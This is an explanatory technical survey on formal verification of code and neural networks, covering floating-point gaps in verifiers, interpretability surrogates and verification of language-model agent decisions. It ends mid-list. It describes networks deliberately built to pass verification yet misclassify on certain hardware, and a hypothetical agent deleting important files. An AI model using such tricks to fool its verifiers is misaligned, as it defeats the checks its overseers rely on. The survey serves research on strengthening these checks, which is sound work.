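The SymCrypt and Cedar projects give a rough idea of how much more proof it takes to verify code directly than to verify a short model of it. For SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues needed 124,777 lines of proof for 16,680 lines of Rust, or about seven and a half lines of proof per line of code. For Cedar, Disselkoen and colleagues wrote 5,714 lines of proof about a model of 11,579 lines of production Rust, or about half a line of proof per line of code. Part of the difference arises because cryptographic code is unusually hard to verify, but proving things only about a short model clearly saves a lot of work.

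AI agents are making it faster to prove that code matches its formal model. Ho and colleagues first spent about six months verifying one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, write and verify a whole additional algorithm, and people needed a few days to review the work. For code like SymCrypt's, the practical case for testing the link instead of proving it is now much weaker than it was when AWS chose testing for Cedar. The case remains strong for distributed systems, because Aeneas does not support concurrency. A machine in changing surroundings also still needs a monitor, since the surroundings have no source code from which to extract a model.

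## Does a verified neural network keep its guarantee when it runs?

A neural network's layers and weights already define a mathematical function, so engineers hardly need a tool to extract a formal model. A neural network verifier proves properties of that function. The function uses real numbers, whereas a computer normally runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but researchers have built networks that pass verification and then get nearly every answer wrong on some computers.

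### What a neural network verifier proves

The property people verify most often is local robustness. If a network labels an image c as a 7, it should give the same label to every image x that differs from c by at most a small distance ε:

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies label(x) = label(c)

Other properties depend on what the inputs mean. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the field's oldest benchmark, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One required property is that it never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

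The simplest way to prove such a property is to push intervals through the layers. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. It uses the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)  
lead = h₁ − h₂

The lead is the correct label's score minus the only other label's score, so the network is right whenever the lead is positive. Suppose the original input is (1.0, 0.5) and each number may change by up to 0.1.

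| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| h₁ | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Lead | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The lead is at least 1.0, so no allowed change alters the label. The true minimum is 1.2. The intervals give a lower figure because they combine the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.9, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.1. In a deep network this slack grows from layer to layer, so leading verifiers also track how each value depends on earlier ones and split hard problems into cases.

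An annual competition compares these tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Tools gain 10 points for a correct verdict and lose 150 for an incorrect one. Some benchmarks contain hidden violations to catch unsound verifiers. The verifier is itself part of the trusted computing base, so the guarantee depends on it being correct. Over two months, an AI coding agent developed most of the tool that came second in 2026. A few verifiers reduce the need to trust the verifier itself by producing a proof that a simpler program can check.

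### Addition in two orders

The 64-bit format known as double precision keeps 53 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but just above that only the even ones. The number 2⁵³ + 1 therefore lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rounding rule turns it into 2⁵³. The result of a short sum then depends on the order:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 0  
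(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

In real arithmetic both answers are 1. Precision can also change the result. The 32-bit format (single precision) keeps only 24 binary digits, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Rounding can break a property that is easy to prove mathematically. In exact arithmetic, the function x ÷ (1 + |x|), which some networks use, never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. The computed result is 0.9375 at x = 15 but roughly 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

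Each neuron in a large network may add up thousands of products. To save time, hardware divides the sum among parallel units, and the order of addition can vary with the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. Each addition is rounded, so a different order can change the sum. Cordeiro and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between the verified network and the running one the "implementation gap". Verifiers read networks in a standard file format, ONNX, which does not specify the order of operations. The software that runs the file may also choose among several algorithms for the same layer, or merge two layers into one, so the file doesn't contain enough information to predict the exact output.

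### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish theoretical from practical soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A theoretically sound verifier gives correct bounds on the network's output in exact real arithmetic. A practically sound verifier gives bounds that contain every output the deployed network can produce, so its guarantee carries over to deployment.

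Carefully designed verifiers allow for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This is enough for theoretical soundness but not for practical soundness, as the sum above shows. If the verifier computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, it places 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the result between 0 and 2, an interval that contains both possible answers, 0 and 1. If it computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 instead, no step needs rounding, and the interval contains only 1. A deployed system that adds in the first order outputs 0, which is outside that interval.

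Szász and colleagues studied environments that use standard floating-point arithmetic with a fixed rounding rule and may add numbers in any order. They proved that in every such environment, the verifier's interval misses a possible output for some inputs if the verifier adds in a certain order. More refined methods have the same weakness, because on a plain sum they reduce to interval bounds or something close to them. Choosing a cautious order is also difficult. Adding the largest numbers first does not always produce the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that does is computationally intractable in general.

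They then tested real verifiers on modified versions of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They built these versions to work normally in some numerical environments and misclassify almost everything in others. One scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor (GPU) with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when given one image at a time and 98.11% when given ten.

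Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. The precision test used, for each configuration, a network that misbehaves in the precision the verifier did not use. The other three tests concerned the order of addition.

| Test | Environments in which the network misbehaved | Configurations that missed the misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 |
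| Order of addition, easiest | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, intermediate | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The network in the hardest ordering test behaved normally in all eight environments. It also behaves normally in exact arithmetic, so the verifiers were right about the formal model. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect the problem, because nobody can list every order that a complex environment might use. This is reasonable if the guarantee is meant to hold on any computer, but an operator who has fixed the hardware and software could fairly object that the harmful order never occurs there. The precision result is harder to dismiss because the harmful behaviour did occur in one of the two most common formats.

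### Does it matter without an adversary?

Rounding has long been a known problem for verifiers. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard refuted robustness proofs by searching for inputs almost exactly at the distance where a network's label changes. They left open how often a network that nobody has tampered with would violate its certificate.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for violations of certified robustness guarantees in three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. A formally verified program issued the certificates using exact fractions, so its own rounding could not have caused any violations. Murray found 30 false certificates for each network, but only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances normally used to certify these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search over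 ordinary digital images found none. The rounding errors were very small, and most images passed certification by a wide margin.

Murray then altered the weights of the digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but this time the search refuted 24 of those certificates at the normal distance. For a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The altered and ordinary networks behave almost identically in real arithmetic, so a certifier that uses real arithmetic cannot distinguish them.

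For a 32-bit network from a trusted source, the gap is probably unimportant at the usual distances, though the evidence comes from an incomplete search on three networks. A real-valued proof is not enough if the weights come from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier. Lower precision also makes the problem worse. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at distances of up to about 9 × 10⁻³, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. Manino and colleagues note that specialised AI hardware often favours 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

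Rounding can also make a violation disappear. Manino and colleagues translated some competition networks into C and replayed the inputs that verifiers had reported as violations. For two of 208 properties, none of the reported inputs violated the property in the C version. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the organisers' report on the competition, also describes inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, and presents a second set of results with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for near misses.

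Such a tolerance changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another reported a near miss as a violation, and the judges could count both as correct. In 2026 the organisers therefore required the input to meet its constraints exactly and checked the output with one fixed version of the software. A near miss in the output still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible but that these verdicts still depend on the implementation.

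### Fixing the order, or making it irrelevant

Interval bounds are practically sound if the network always performs its operations in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. Engineers can specify the order by writing the network as ordinary C code, which a general-purpose software verifier can then analyze.

Manino and colleagues tried this with eight such verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools have improved over the years, but they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Even a correct verdict would depend on the compiler keeping the order of arithmetic operations, and on the mathematical library, since libraries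 round functions such as the hyperbolic tangent differently.

Fixed-point arithmetic stores each number as a whole number of small steps, so addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum overflows. With steps of 1/256, for example, 0.3 becomes 77 steps, or about 0.3008. The program rounds only when it converts a number to steps or scales a result back, and each time the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to achieve practically sound verification.

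Converting the weights to integers changes the network slightly, so a proof about the original doesn't automatically cover the converted version. One has to either verify the integer network itself or add a bound on the difference between the two networks. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that integer networks also need different verification methods, such as integer programming or solvers that work on individual bits.

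### Leaving room for rounding

Murray instead keeps floating-point arithmetic and proves a limit on how much rounding can change the result. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast a function can change. Here, the winning label's lead over another label can shrink by at most L per unit of distance from the original input. If the lead at that input is m, then in real arithmetic the other label cannot overtake the winner within distance ε if m > Lε.

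The running network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore uses the constant of the real-valued network and subtracts two allowances for rounding. Let m now be the lead that the computer calculates for the original input. It may differ from the real-valued lead by up to E₁. For any other input within distance ε, the two leads may differ by up to E₂. The certificate requires, for every competing label:

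m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

If m is 0.50, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3, then Lε is 0.36, which leaves 0.14 for rounding. Allowances of 0.01 each fit within that total, but allowances of 0.08 each add up to more than it. This is the same margin argument used for surrogates, with the real-valued network as the surrogate for the running one.

The allowances hold for any order of addition, according to a standard result in numerical analysis. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, but the machine-checked version assumes that the computer adds the numbers from first to last.

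Murray tested the certifier on six networks, the smallest with 216,000 parameters. It rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had refuted. On five of the networks, allowing for 32-bit rounding reduced the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points. For the colour photographs, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, but comparing the network with a 64-bit run before deployment raised it to 33.0%. Each certificate took a few milliseconds on a laptop.

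The method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Each 16-bit rounding can change a result by up to one part in 2,048. The first layer of the photograph classifier adds 3,072 products, so in the worst case the accumulated error can exceed the sum. Many chips multiply in 16 bits and add in 32. This should reduce the error considerably, but Murray's theory does not yet cover it.

The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. The guarantee also assumes standard rounding at every step, so it doesn't cover hardware that fuses several operations into one. Lipschitz certification has scaled to networks with billions of parameters, but only in real arithmetic.

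Murray names one earlier public tool, ERAN, as sound for floating-point networks of this size. However, ERAN's DeepPoly method was among those that failed two of the tests by Szász and colleagues. Both assessments may be correct, because those tests required a verdict to hold for every precision and order of operations, not just for one stated format. In Murray's comparison on five networks, ERAN lost most of its verified accuracy on three of them when it accounted for only part of the 32-bit rounding.

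### One definition for running and proving

*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different part of the implementation gap. Engineers usually write a network in one program and export it to a file for the verifier, and the export can change what the network computes. With TorchLean, engineers define the network once, in Lean. The system turns that definition into a graph of operations, which it uses both to run the network and to prove properties of it. It can evaluate the graph on real numbers, on intervals, or in a model of 32-bit arithmetic that specifies every bit.

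The verified examples are small. The main robustness example is a single-layer digit classifier with 64 inputs and 10 outputs. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and a checker in Lean certified 318 of them as robust. Of 30 competition problems with a larger digit classifier, Lean's interval bounds proved none and its more refined bounds proved six. External tools found bounds for 13, but those count as proved only after Lean has checked them.

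Modeling rounding exactly is also slow. One stage of a control example took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level model. For the competition problems, George and colleagues used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers instead. Lean's kernel cannot check calculations with those numbers, so these results depend on the computer's arithmetic in a way that a proof about real numbers or intervals does not.

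TorchLean can run networks on GPUs, but its proofs don't cover the GPU code. George and colleagues explicitly assume that this code agrees with the formal graph. Engineers can test that assumption by comparing outputs, as AWS did for Cedar. A TorchLean proof therefore applies to a network running on a GPU only to the extent that those tests support the assumption, and only if the deployed system loads the weights that were analysed in Lean.

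## Can a proof about an interpretable version of a network cover the network?

Neural network verifiers analyse a network's weights directly, but they can only handle networks far smaller than a leading language model. Another approach is to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its answers, to derive a simpler version of the network, and then try to prove theorems about that version.

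The interpretable version may be a program, a circuit or a replacement model. An extracted program is ordinary code supposed to follow the same algorithm as the network. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that produces some behaviour while the other parts stay at fixed values. A replacement model is a copy of the network in which researchers have swapped some parts for more interpretable ones trained to imitate the originals. In each case, a proof about the interpretable version covers the network only if someone can show how closely the two agree, and on which inputs.

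### Extracting a program

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that neural networks are powerful because they learn well, and that once a network is trained, conventional code could execute the learned algorithm just as efficiently. They propose using AI to extract the algorithm, rewrite it as code and prove that the code meets its specification. The code would then run in place of the network.

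Under this plan, the operator runs the program instead of the network, so a proof about the program doesn't have to carry over to the network. A mistake in the extraction might make the program less capable, but a theorem about the program would still hold. If the operator keeps running the network and uses the program only as evidence that the network is safe, the same mistake could make the theorem false for the network.

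Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the extraction for small recurrent networks. These process a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The method, called MIPS, has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler equivalent form, then round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.
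3. Group the recorded hidden states into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which encode the output digit and the carry.
4. Find simple formulas for the moves between clusters and write them out in Python.

MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark contained only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so MIPS's 30 failures were failures to extract a program from the network.

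Both the rounding and the clustering discard detail. Michaud and colleagues judged each program by its accuracy on the task, which is the right test if the program will replace the network. That test doesn't prove that the program and the network agree on every input.

### Sixteen correct answers and a false theorem

A network with five neurons is enough to show how such a proof can fail to transfer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses one that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they knew exactly how it works. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer computes:

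e = ReLU(a − b − 1)  
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)  
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)  
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer computes:

output = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If a and b are equal, both e and f are 0. The values of g and h depend on c and d in the same way. So e, f, g and h add up to 2 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The output is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise.

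Suppose someone extracts a Boolean program that converts positive numbers to true and negative numbers to false, then evaluates the same formula. It matches the network on all 16 inputs, and it is easy to prove that it returns true only if c differs from d. But suppose the network receives a = 2:

| Quantity | a = 1, b = −1, c = d = 1 | a = 2, b = −1, c = d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 2 |
| f, g and h | 0 | 0 |
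| Network's output | 0 | 1 |
| Program's output | False | False |

When a = 2, the network outputs 1 (true) even though c and d are equal, so the theorem that holds for the program does not hold for the network.

The theorem does transfer if other software rejects every input except 1 and −1, because the 16 cases then cover everything the network can receive. One can also prove that the program and the network agree on a wider range. Suppose every input lies within 0.1 of 1 or −1, and an output above 0.5 counts as true. If c and d have the same sign, they differ by at most 0.2, so g and h are 0. Since a and b differ by at most 2.2, e + f is at most 1.2 and the output at most 0.2. The same argument applies if a and b have the same sign. If both pairs have opposite signs, e + f and g + h are each at least 0.8, so the output is at least 0.6. The two therefore agree throughout this range, which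 contains infinitely many inputs.

### Correct outputs from the wrong steps

Nobody knows how to write a short program that does what a large language model does, so researchers usually replace parts of the model instead. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the information at each word. An MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature based on the text that activates it. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature computed at one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers.

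A cross-layer transcoder trained on the XOR network reproduced the outputs of both layers exactly but used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer formed a lookup table that supplied the final answer directly. Four each recognised one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detected pairs that did not differ. In the real network, the answer depends on e, f, g and h, and removing the last neuron removes the answer. Anyone who relied on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network has no intermediate step. Ordinary transcoders, each of which predicts a single layer, recovered both steps.

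The training objective encourages this shortcut. It penalises each active feature according to the combined length of its contributions, which grows slowly as the feature contributes to more layers. Four contributions of length 1, to four different layers, have a combined length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, not 4. Extending an early feature to later layers therefore often adds less to the penalty than activating another feature there.

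The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, nearly all the influence on the predicted word came from the cross-layer transcoder's first two layers.

The two kinds of transcoder also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the cross-layer explanation, Gemma only recalls memorised text. The ordinary transcoders, however, contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers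 acknowledge that the cross-layer explanation could still be correct, because nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism.

Readers of the study's online version raised several objections. One wanted to see inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the transcoder and the XOR network give different outputs. This reader cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still take different steps. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature.

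A theorem about the outputs of an interpretable surrogate transfers to the original network if the two networks' outputs agree on every relevant input, whatever steps produce them. A theorem about the steps themselves, for example that a model always uses a certain feature before answering, also requires mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the original. Mechanistic faithfulness is also a reason to expect the outputs to agree on untested inputs.

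Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, produced unfaithful steps in a single layer. The original network takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder normally finds this solution. Olah then made one list, [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that responds to that list and outputs all three 1s at once, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than three. The original network processes this list the same way as any other.

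The output is still about right for the repeated list itself, but it goes wrong when an input changes slightly. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first absolute value should change, but the memorised feature raises all three. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, which removed the memorised feature but left some of the other features slightly distorted.

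Olah presents this as preliminary. Training might satisfy the new penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. In real networks, where many features share the same neurons, an exact match might not be desirable. Jacobians could in principle support a proof, because two functions are equal throughout a connected domain if they agree at one point and have the same Jacobian everywhere in it. But training compares the Jacobians only at sampled inputs.

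### Replacement models of language models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders for two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their full replacement model, transcoder features replace all the MLPs, while attention works as before. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The original predicted the correct token for these prompts with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text may well be higher.

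To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, measure the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's, and add it back as a constant called an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, and some scaling factors. The local replacement model then matches the original's output exactly on that prompt.

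This exact match holds for only one prompt. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 and the transcoder outputs 4, so the error term is 1. If the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6 on another prompt, adding the old error term gives 7 instead of 9. A theorem about the local replacement model's output therefore covers only one input, and running the original network on that input gives its output directly.

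Ameisen and colleagues use interpretable versions of a network to form hypotheses about its mechanisms, which they then test by intervening on the original network. They also disturbed features in both the interpretable version and the original and compared the effects. These were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute something different from the original network on other inputs.

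The error terms and frozen attention can also hide the part of the computation that matters. Claude correctly answered B, for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The local replacement model linked this answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how Claude had picked that option. Claude also refused a request for malware disguised with odd spelling and capitals, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led it to refuse, because nearly everything in the replacement model at the disguised words was error terms.

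### Agreement on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how simplified models behave on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small language models on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the model attends, for example by reducing them from 32 dimensions to four.

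With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Another simplified version, which attended to only one earlier position at a time, matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. A safety argument based on this version would overstate how well the original handles deep nesting. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between the original and simplified versions of models trained on Java code when they tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

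The margin argument for surrogates needs a proved bound on the largest error, not just tests. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, obtained such bounds with a neural network verifier. For an MLP M, a transcoder T and a set H of internal states that might arise from rewordings of a sentence, they look for the smallest δ for which they can prove:

‖M(h) − T(h)‖ ≤ δ for every h in H

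The norm is the largest difference in any single coordinate. A single network combines M and T and outputs the difference, which the verifier bounds. The same method works for sparse autoencoders, which use features to reconstruct a model's internal state at one layer.

In GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved an error bound δ below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1, but rewording a sentence can change the model's own state by about as much. The proved bounds were larger at later layers. A search for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so the increase isn't just due to the verifier's bounds being loose. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier's bounds in the training objective cut its proved error by about 90%.

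The labels people read from the features are even less stable. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the least stable layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, about eight or nine of the 20 stayed the same on average, and only about two did when another model rephrased the whole sentence. Some of these changes may accurately reflect changes in the language model, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word replacements. Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 features provably stayed the same.

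Each of these bounds covers a single layer. Covering the whole model also requires proving that every state leaving one block of layers falls within the set H assumed for the next. Ladner and Althoff could not yet do this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for instance, their set was about five times too small.

### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is made of the network's own parts, but it still has to be compared with the full network, because removing the other parts can change the output. Researchers usually remove parts one at a time and check on sample inputs that the output barely changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the sample check with a proof that the outputs of the circuit and the full network stay within a fixed tolerance of each other for every input in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images.

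On four image benchmarks, all the circuits found with a verifier met this standard, compared with between 9.5% and 46.5% of those found by sampling. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, certified circuits had about 19 filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern) on average, while sampled ones had 16. Finding a certified circuit took about 50 minutes, and finding a sampled one took a quarter of a second. The networks were small vision models, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle the largest models.

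Even a proof of exact agreement may not identify the mechanism. In one of their examples, a network combines six parts with XOR, and its output always equals the input x₂. One part computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, and combining those also gives x₂:

x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂

The first part alone forms a circuit that matches the network on every input, and so do the other two parts together. If any part were removed from either circuit, that circuit would no longer match the network on every input.

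Language models show similar ambiguity. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for one task, copying a token that appeared earlier in the text. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections but worked about equally well when swapped. They also found that a common way of testing circuits keeps every outgoing connection from the selected parts, including connections outside the circuit. Such a test therefore evaluates a larger circuit than the one reported, and the extra connections raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

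*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes much of this ambiguity to redundancy in large networks, where several pathways can each produce the same behaviour. It also reviews evidence that common interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and recommends running each method on such networks as a control. Despite these problems, a certified circuit can support a theorem about outputs, but a claim that the circuit is the mechanism needs more evidence.

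### Proving a bound on the actual weights

All of these methods first produce a simpler object and then have to relate it to the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of the network to guide the proof of a theorem about the original weights.

Their networks receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. Each has a single attention layer and no MLP. They studied one network and found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. The same explanation fitted all 151 networks they trained from different random starting points.

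One can find a network's exact accuracy by running it on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Gross and colleagues instead wrote programs that examine the weights and calculate a lower bound on accuracy. For each program C, they proved that for any weights w:

C(w) ≤ accuracy(w)

The explanation helps in designing C, but the theorem holds even if the explanation is wrong. If the explanation misses something important, C must allow for the worst the missing part could do, and the bound falls. The theorem is then weak but still true of the network, unlike the theorem in the XOR example, which was false of the network because the program was wrong.

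They tried 102 strategies. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Strategy | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Analyse the network's three pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the calculation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two of the pathways by their main patterns | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
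| Make the same approximation, with a cruder bound on what is left over | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last strategy produces a true but useless bound. The leftover parts of the weights look like noise and have little effect in practice, but unless we know how the noise in different parts combines, a proof has to assume the worst combination. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors.

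The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a 2026 successor, gives a rule for how the error bound grows from one layer to the next. If a layer can stretch a difference by a factor of at most K, then:

error bound after the layer = K × error bound before it + new error

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 in every layer, the bound after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

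*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to compare explanations from any source, because better explanations allow tighter bounds and shorter proofs. The kind of theorem also matters for safety, since a proved accuracy of 95.3% doesn't identify the inputs that fail. The method also needs a formal score for each answer, which is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers but hard for most of what a language model does.

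Gross and colleagues designed their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a single set of features trained to reconstruct many layers at once. Much of the error comes from features that act together on the same neuron, so the researchers added a training penalty that concentrates each neuron's input on one dominant feature. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature's average share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The resulting bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model.

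## Can a language model's decisions be verified through a simpler model of them?

Another way to simplify a language model is to describe only its policy, the rule that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions, and ignore how the model computes it. This suits agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a compiler or a booking system. Nobody can list everything an agent might write, but its tool calls are separate actions, so a specification can forbid it to cancel a booking before checking whether the passenger has already flown.

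A proof about an agent's decisions can concern the language model itself, a simpler model fitted to its recorded behaviour, or another component that chooses or restricts the actions.

### Markov decision processes and Markov chains

A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Suppose an agent is tidying a shared folder. As long as it is still working, it can choose at each step to delete files quickly or carefully:

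| Action | Still working | Finished | Important file lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 |

A policy settles which action the agent takes. What remains is a Markov chain, in which each state has only one set of probabilities for the next state. Suppose the agent always works quickly, and let p be the probability that it eventually loses an important file. Either it loses one at the next step, or it is still working and faces the same risk again:

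p = 0.01 + 0.90p, so p = 0.01 ÷ 0.10 = 0.10

For the careful policy, the same calculation gives 0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.02.

A probabilistic model checker such as Storm solves equations of this kind for chains with many states. Users usually write the requirement in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which can express, for example, that the probability of ever losing an important file is at most 5%. The careful policy satisfies this requirement and the quick one violates it. A simulation would estimate the probability from sample runs, but Storm computes it from the whole chain, with only a small numerical error.

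### Asking the language model in every state

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, built the chain by querying the language model itself. Their tool needs a Markov decision process for the task and works as follows:

1. It writes the starting state into a prompt that explains the task and asks for an action.
2. The language model answers, and a parser turns the answer into an action.
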